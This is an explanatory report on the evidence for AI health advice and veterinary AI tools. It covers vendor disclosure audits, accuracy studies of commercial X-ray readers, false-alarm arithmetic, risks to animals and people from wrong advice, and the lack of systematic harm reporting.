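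Some AI advice is better than what people would get otherwise. In the SymptomAI study, doctors read 517 of the conversations and listed the most likely diagnoses. A second group of doctors compared these lists with the AI's, without knowing who wrote them. The AI's lists were significantly more likely to include the diagnosis that the participant later reported, and the second group ranked them first in over half of cases, compared with a third expected by chance. The comparison favoured the AI somewhat, because the first group could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The study did not measure whether participants sought the right care or recovered sooner.

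Better diagnosis does not always lead to better decisions, but a German trial found that software can improve decisions too. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 600 adults how urgently they would seek care for a set of symptoms, then showed them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker. Participants read the advice but did not use either product. Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with the March 2024 version of ChatGPT. However, another study in the systematic review found that Ada recommended more urgent care than necessary in 57.1% of cases.

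AI may be safest when a doctor sees the patient soon afterwards. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google tool that helps people prepare for appointments with a plain chatbot built on the same model. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the tool and 57.0% after using the plain chatbot. Everyone in the study used AI, so the study does not show how either compares with no help.

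In another Google-funded study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This result is encouraging, but people using a chatbot at home have nobody to make those corrections.

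There is also evidence that chatbots designed as treatment can help. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms improved more in chatbot users than in people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison for a treatment, but a realistic one for people who cannot get a therapist. The result does not apply to general chatbots, which their makers did not design or test as therapy.

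Chatbots reach people who have trouble getting care. Texas 2036 reports that 40% of uninsured Americans use AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured ones. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that 14% of people in the West Health survey who had recently used AI for health information said they could not pay for a doctor's visit. These figures do not show that chatbots improve these people's health. If a premarket review kept chatbots from answering health questions, many of them would go back to search engines, which served the Oxford participants at least as well as the chatbots of 2024 did. It is unknown whether that is still true of current chatbots, but a trial in people without a regular doctor could test this.

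## Evidence on the accuracy and harms of veterinary AI

Researchers have published many tests of the health advice that chatbots give people, but a vet choosing an AI tool for a clinic often can't find any test results for it. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) measured how much companies publish about the veterinary AI tools they sell.

### What vendors disclose

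Between 17 and 24 November 2025, Brundage, who works at the University of Wisconsin-Madison's veterinary school, searched for AI products on sale to North American vets for clinical work. The search covered exhibitor lists from three large veterinary conferences, the business sites Crunchbase and LinkedIn, the Apple and Google app stores, and ordinary web results. Brundage found 71 products, not counting billing and scheduling software or apps for pet owners.

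Each product could earn a point for each of 25 kinds of information, which Brundage adapted from standards for human medicine. The 25 included the number of training images, the breeds and species in them, the results of testing on separate cases, and the situations in which the tool is known to fail. A product earned a point only for something a reader could check, such as a training set of 10,000 images, and not for a claim like "world-class accuracy." It also earned no point for information that a vet could see only after booking a sales demonstration or signing a confidentiality agreement.

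The average score was 6.4%, and 45 of the 71 products (63%) earned no points. Brundage's results for the two main groups show that even more products lacked published evidence of accuracy. "Generative" tools here include programs that write up consultations, summarise records or suggest diagnoses to vets.

| Information published | Imaging tools (19) | Generative tools (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed evidence or accuracy figures | 7 | 1 |
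| Use of a separate set of test cases | 5 | 1 |
| Margins of error | 3 | 0 |
| Known ways of failing | 1 | 0 |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the training animals | 0 | 1 |

Imaging tools are easier to evaluate than tools that write summaries, because a biopsy or an operation can show whether a reading was right. But the difficulty of evaluation does not explain why almost no company says which animals' data it used to train its software, since disclosing this requires no testing.

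The lack of evidence for generative tools matters because they make mistakes that vets may not notice. Brundage cites a study of AI note-takers in human medicine that found errors in 70% of draft notes. A doctor or vet can spot a false statement by reading the note, but has to remember the consultation to spot an omission. Some veterinary products also suggest diagnoses and treatments.

A low score does not prove that a product is inaccurate. Companies may have test results that they share only with customers, and some may have published more since November 2025. Brundage also did the scoring alone, although a second scoring of 14 products gave nearly the same results. Many vets already use AI. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making* (Heinlein, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 3,968 veterinary professionals in which 39.2% used AI in medical practice.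 Respondents' most common concern was its reliability and accuracy.

### Tests of commercial X-ray readers

Three of the main published tests examined software from the company Vetology. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for the detection of confirmed pleural effusion* (Müller, Solano and Tsunemi, 2022) tested whether it could detect fluid around dogs' lungs. *Comparison of artificial intelligence to the veterinary radiologist's diagnosis* (Kim, Fischetti and colleagues, 2022) tested it on fluid inside the lungs caused by heart failure. Heinlein describes a third test, by Pomerantz and colleagues, on lung nodules and masses.

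*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) compared a rival product, SignalRAY, with 11 specialist radiologists. *Pilot study* (Ma, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial products on X-rays of dogs' abdomens.

| Test | Animals | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 62 dogs | Fluid around the lungs | 90.2% | 85.7% |
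| Kim and colleagues | 481 dogs | Fluid in the lungs from heart failure | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Pomerantz and colleagues | 88 dogs | Lung nodules and masses | 55.4% | 93.8% |
| Ndiaye and colleagues | 40 dogs, 10 cats | Many kinds of finding | 68.8% | 94.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 53 dogs | Blocked small intestine | 23–69% | Not reported |

University researchers carried out most of these tests. The exception is Kim and colleagues' study at the Animal Medical Center in New York. One co-author was on the team that developed the software, and he also did part of the statistical analysis.

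Vetology's software found about nine in ten cases of fluid but little more than half of the nodules and masses. A vet who had read only the first two studies could easily trust it too much when looking for cancer. Brundage warns of this "halo effect", in which a company cites a good study of one finding while selling a product that reports on dozens.

In the test by Müller and colleagues, surgery, scans or a needle sample had confirmed the fluid in every affected dog, which is a strength. However, the 21 comparison dogs all had normal chests, so the task was easier than in a clinic, where the software also has to distinguish fluid from tumours and other diseases. Even so, the software misidentified fat near one healthy dog's heart as fluid.

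Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that SignalRAY performed almost as well as the best radiologist. Its overall accuracy was 90.2%, but 84% of the findings were normal, so a program that called everything normal would have been 84% accurate. SignalRAY missed nearly a third of the abnormalities, while the typical radiologist missed fewer than a fifth.

In a commentary that reuses the title *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) also point out that the original study defined the correct answer as the majority view of the observers, which included the SignalRAY software itself. This is a good reason to doubt SignalRAY's high ranking. It is less of a reason to doubt that the software misses many abnormalities, because counting its own answers towards the majority should have made its results look better.

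Ma and colleagues used X-rays from ordinary practices. Surgery, scans, post-mortems or other evidence had confirmed each dog's diagnosis. They concluded that none of the six products appeared suitable for clinical use in its current form. Only two of the 53 dogs had no disease, so the study provides little evidence about how often the products raise false alarms in healthy dogs.

Asteris' *Vet AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026) describes a dog that had swallowed a river stone, which was clearly visible in both X-rays. Two AI products classified the images as normal, and a third detected an abnormality but not the blockage. Asteris has a commercial interest in reporting such errors because it sells a system for sending images to human radiologists. Joslyn, who worked on both the six-product test and the commentary, may also have a commercial interest, since The Vet Vault's *AI Radiology for Vets*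 (2025) calls him an entrepreneur.

All these results describe older software. Ndiaye and colleagues used the July 2022 version of SignalRAY, and Ma and colleagues ran their tests in late 2024. Current products may be better, but a vet would need new tests to know. In Veterinary Vertex's *AI in Veterinary Diagnostic Imaging*, the radiologist Ryan Appleby discusses a joint statement by the American and European colleges of veterinary radiology. The colleges found that no veterinary imaging product then on sale met established standards for transparency, validation or safety.

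### Why most alarms can be false

As the earlier tumour example showed, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when a disease is rare. Kim and colleagues tested a real product on X-rays of dogs that came to an emergency department at night, when no radiologist was available. A radiologist who later read the images found fluid from heart failure in 46 of the 481 dogs. The software raised 75 alarms, of which 42 (56%) were correct and 33 were false.

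Now suppose a chain of clinics uses the same software on 10,000 routine chest X-rays, and only 1% of the dogs have the condition:

1. Of the 100 dogs with fluid, the software detects 91.3%, or about 91, and misses nine.
2. Of the 9,900 dogs without it, the software wrongly flags 7.6%, or about 752.
3. The clinics therefore get about 843 alarms, and only 91 of them (11%) are correct.

The same thing happens in human medicine. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* tested a commercial product on 5,722 chest X-rays from a British centre, where 1.6% of patients had cancer. Only 5.6% of the software's alarms were for patients with cancer.

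An all-clear is much more reliable. In the example, the software clears about 9,157 dogs and is wrong about nine of them, roughly one in 1,000. This is partly because the disease is rare. A vet who cleared every dog without looking would be wrong about only one in 100.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the vet does next. An ultrasound scan would cost the owner money but might correct the mistake. Treating the dog for heart failure straight away could be dangerous if it has something else. In Kim and colleagues' study, 17 of the 33 false alarms were for chests that looked normal, and four were for dogs with pneumonia.

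### Owners who ask chatbots

Horse & Hound reported in July 2026 that about 10% of UK pet owners routinely use AI for advice on looking after their animals. The figure comes from the Animal Kindness Index, an annual survey of almost 7,000 people by the animal welfare charity RSPCA. The most common reasons for using AI were checking a sick pet's symptoms (62%), understanding behaviour and body language (49%), and diet (30%). If those percentages apply to the routine users, about 6% of pet owners regularly ask AI about symptoms.

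Vets surveyed by the British Veterinary Association gave a higher estimate, about one client in seven. Vets can only guess what clients do at home, but the RSPCA counted only routine users, so it would have missed an owner who asked once in an emergency.

The RSPCA's Gemma Hope called using chatbots to check pets' symptoms a possible "ticking time bomb", because owners might become complacent and leave illnesses untreated. Her fear is reasonable, but the survey does not show how many owners left illnesses untreated for this reason. Some may have gone to a vet sooner because a chatbot told them to.

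A convincing test of chatbots that advise animal owners would resemble the Oxford experiment. Vets would write cases and agree how urgent each was. Ordinary owners would then describe the animals to a chatbot and decide what to do. A single conversation, such as AAVSB's exchange with ChatGPT about a dog's pancreatitis, cannot show how often the advice is wrong.

The results for people give some reason for concern because participants in the Oxford study left out important symptoms even when they had the whole case in front of them. A pet owner may not know which symptoms matter. A male cat that keeps straining in its litter tray may look constipated but have a blocked urethra, which can kill it within days if untreated. If the owner asks only about constipation, the chatbot would have to ask whether the cat is passing urine.

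Good results on human cases do not show that a chatbot is safe for animals. In a woman, straining to urinate usually means a bladder infection, which is rarely an emergency. A chatbot trained mostly on text about people could treat the same sign as no more urgent in a cat, where it can be an emergency.

### Harms particular to animals

Heinlein argues that animals may be at greater risk from AI than human patients because they cannot communicate or make decisions about their own care. This argument is most persuasive when a chatbot's advice delays care, because a man whose chest pain gets worse can call an ambulance even if the chatbot told him to wait, while a dog that gets worse overnight depends on somebody noticing.

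Meomartino, Costanza and colleagues say that blockages from swallowed objects are common in small animals and that prompt diagnosis is essential. In the test of six AI X-ray readers, the best product missed 31% of small intestinal blockages and the worst missed 77%. The products made these errors on stored images. In a clinic, a vet might overrule the software after feeling a lump in the dog's belly, or might trust it and send the dog home, delaying treatment.

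Delays also put horses at risk. Lucy Grieve of the British Equine Veterinary Association told Horse & Hound that AI may not recognise when an apparently minor problem is a sign of serious disease.

A wrong reading can also lead to euthanasia. A person with a suspicious shadow on the lung would normally have more tests before anyone made an irreversible decision. The owner of a 13-year-old dog, told that the software has found several nodules, might decide against a CT scan because of its cost and have the dog put down the same day. Pomerantz and colleagues found that the software reported masses in two of 32 normal chests, which makes such a mistake plausible, but their results do not show how often it happens in practice. Without a post-mortem, the owner and the vet will probably never learn that the dog was healthy.

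Treating an animal at home can be dangerous because some products that are safe for people are poisonous to animals. Paracetamol can kill a cat, and xylitol, a sweetener in some peanut butters, is toxic to dogs. Vets knew about these poisonings long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot might suggest a human remedy for an animal or fail to warn an owner who mentions one. The case of the man who replaced his table salt with bromide after consulting ChatGPT shows that this kind of mistake is possible, but it is not evidence of how often pets are poisoned this way.

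### How harm can reach people

Bad advice about animals can also harm people, most directly through food. Drugs remain in an animal's body for a time after treatment, so farmers must wait a set period before selling its milk or meat. Residues in milk or meat sold too early are a documented problem, and regulators test for them. An AI tool could make this problem worse by giving a farmer the waiting period for the wrong drug or dose.

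American dairies already have some protection against drug residues, because they test tanker loads of milk for the most common family of antibiotics before processing it. The test works whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a vet or poor record-keeping. It is less useful for drugs outside that family.

The second risk is antibiotic resistance. Using antibiotics in animals is known to encourage resistant bacteria, some of which spread to people. Software that wrongly reports pneumonia could lead vets to prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily, but correctly ruling out pneumonia would prevent unnecessary prescriptions, so AI could increase or reduce antibiotic use overall. Most of these drugs need a prescription, so a vet would usually have to accept the software's mistake before it did any harm.

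People can also catch infections from animals. Dogs can spread leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, through their urine, and American farm workers have caught bird flu from dairy cows since 2024. Rabies is nearly always fatal once symptoms begin, but prompt treatment after a bite prevents it.

AI could make these infections more likely by missing the disease in the animal. A dog with leptospirosis may have little more than vomiting and a fever at first, and an app might suggest a bland diet. The dog's owner would then keep cleaning up after it without gloves. A vet who suspected leptospirosis could warn the family, and in many places vets must report rabies to the authorities. An app has no such duty, and it may never mention the owner's health if asked only about the dog.

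All three hazards are documented, but AI's contribution to them is inferred from how people might use it. Infections are probably the most worrying, because a family living with a sick dog has no safeguard comparable to the milk test.

### Evidence of benefit

The strongest argument for veterinary AI is the shortage of specialists. Ndiaye and colleagues report that the American and European colleges of veterinary radiology together have fewer than 2,000 members to serve both continents. SignalRAY alone interprets about 50,000 X-rays a week for more than 2,300 clinics. Without the software, a general vet would read many of these images unaided.

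That vet is therefore often a fairer comparison than a specialist. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier test on 120 chest X-rays of dogs and cats, in which AI made significantly fewer errors than vets with varying levels of experience. It also made fewer errors than vets who had its help and could overrule it.

This result weakens the usual assurance that a vet will catch the software's mistakes. Joslyn and colleagues add that general vets may lack the training in radiology to question the software's reading. Ndiaye and colleagues cite a large study in human medicine in which AI often made radiologists less accurate. That study found it was best to give each case to either the software or a person, rather than have both work on the same image.

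AI can also save time. In the New York study, the software took an average of 2.45 minutes to produce a report, and it agreed with the radiologist on 402 of the 406 dogs it cleared. A vet treating a dog with breathing trouble at night may find that useful, even if the software's positive findings need checking. But the study did not measure whether using the software improved dogs' survival.

Owners may benefit too, especially if they live far from a clinic or can't afford a visit. The RSPCA accepts that AI can help with everyday matters such as play and enrichment. For a sick animal, the benefit depends on what the owner would have done otherwise. A chatbot could save a dog's life by persuading its owner to drive two hours to an emergency clinic, but it could also cause a death by reassuring an owner who was about to call a vet.

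### Why nobody knows the rate of harm

Tests measure how often software is wrong about a set of images. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often vets or owners act on the errors, and what then happens to the animals. Nobody collects this information systematically, and makers of animal-only devices don't have to report injuries to the FDA.

SignalRAY's figures show why individual clinics cannot fill the gap. If each animal has three X-rays, 50,000 images a week come from roughly 17,000 animals. If wrong readings seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them, about 870 animals would be harmed each year, but an average clinic would see only one case every two or three years. Each vet might reasonably put it down to bad luck. A regulator that received all the reports could see whether the same error kept happening.

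Updates make errors even harder to trace. SignalRAY changes continuously and has no version numbers, so a vet who discovers a mistake in June may not be able to tell whether the software would still make it in July. The American Animal Hospital Association's *AI radiology tools in vet med* notes that the profession has no standard way of using and monitoring such tools.

Mandatory reports would still miss many cases, because people can report only the errors they discover. A dog that dies at home of an undetected tumour may seem to have died of old age. To find the undiscovered errors, somebody would have to send specialists a random sample of the software's readings, including the ones it called normal, and follow the animals afterwards. The companies are best placed to do this because they already hold the images, but no American rule requires them to do it or to publish the results.
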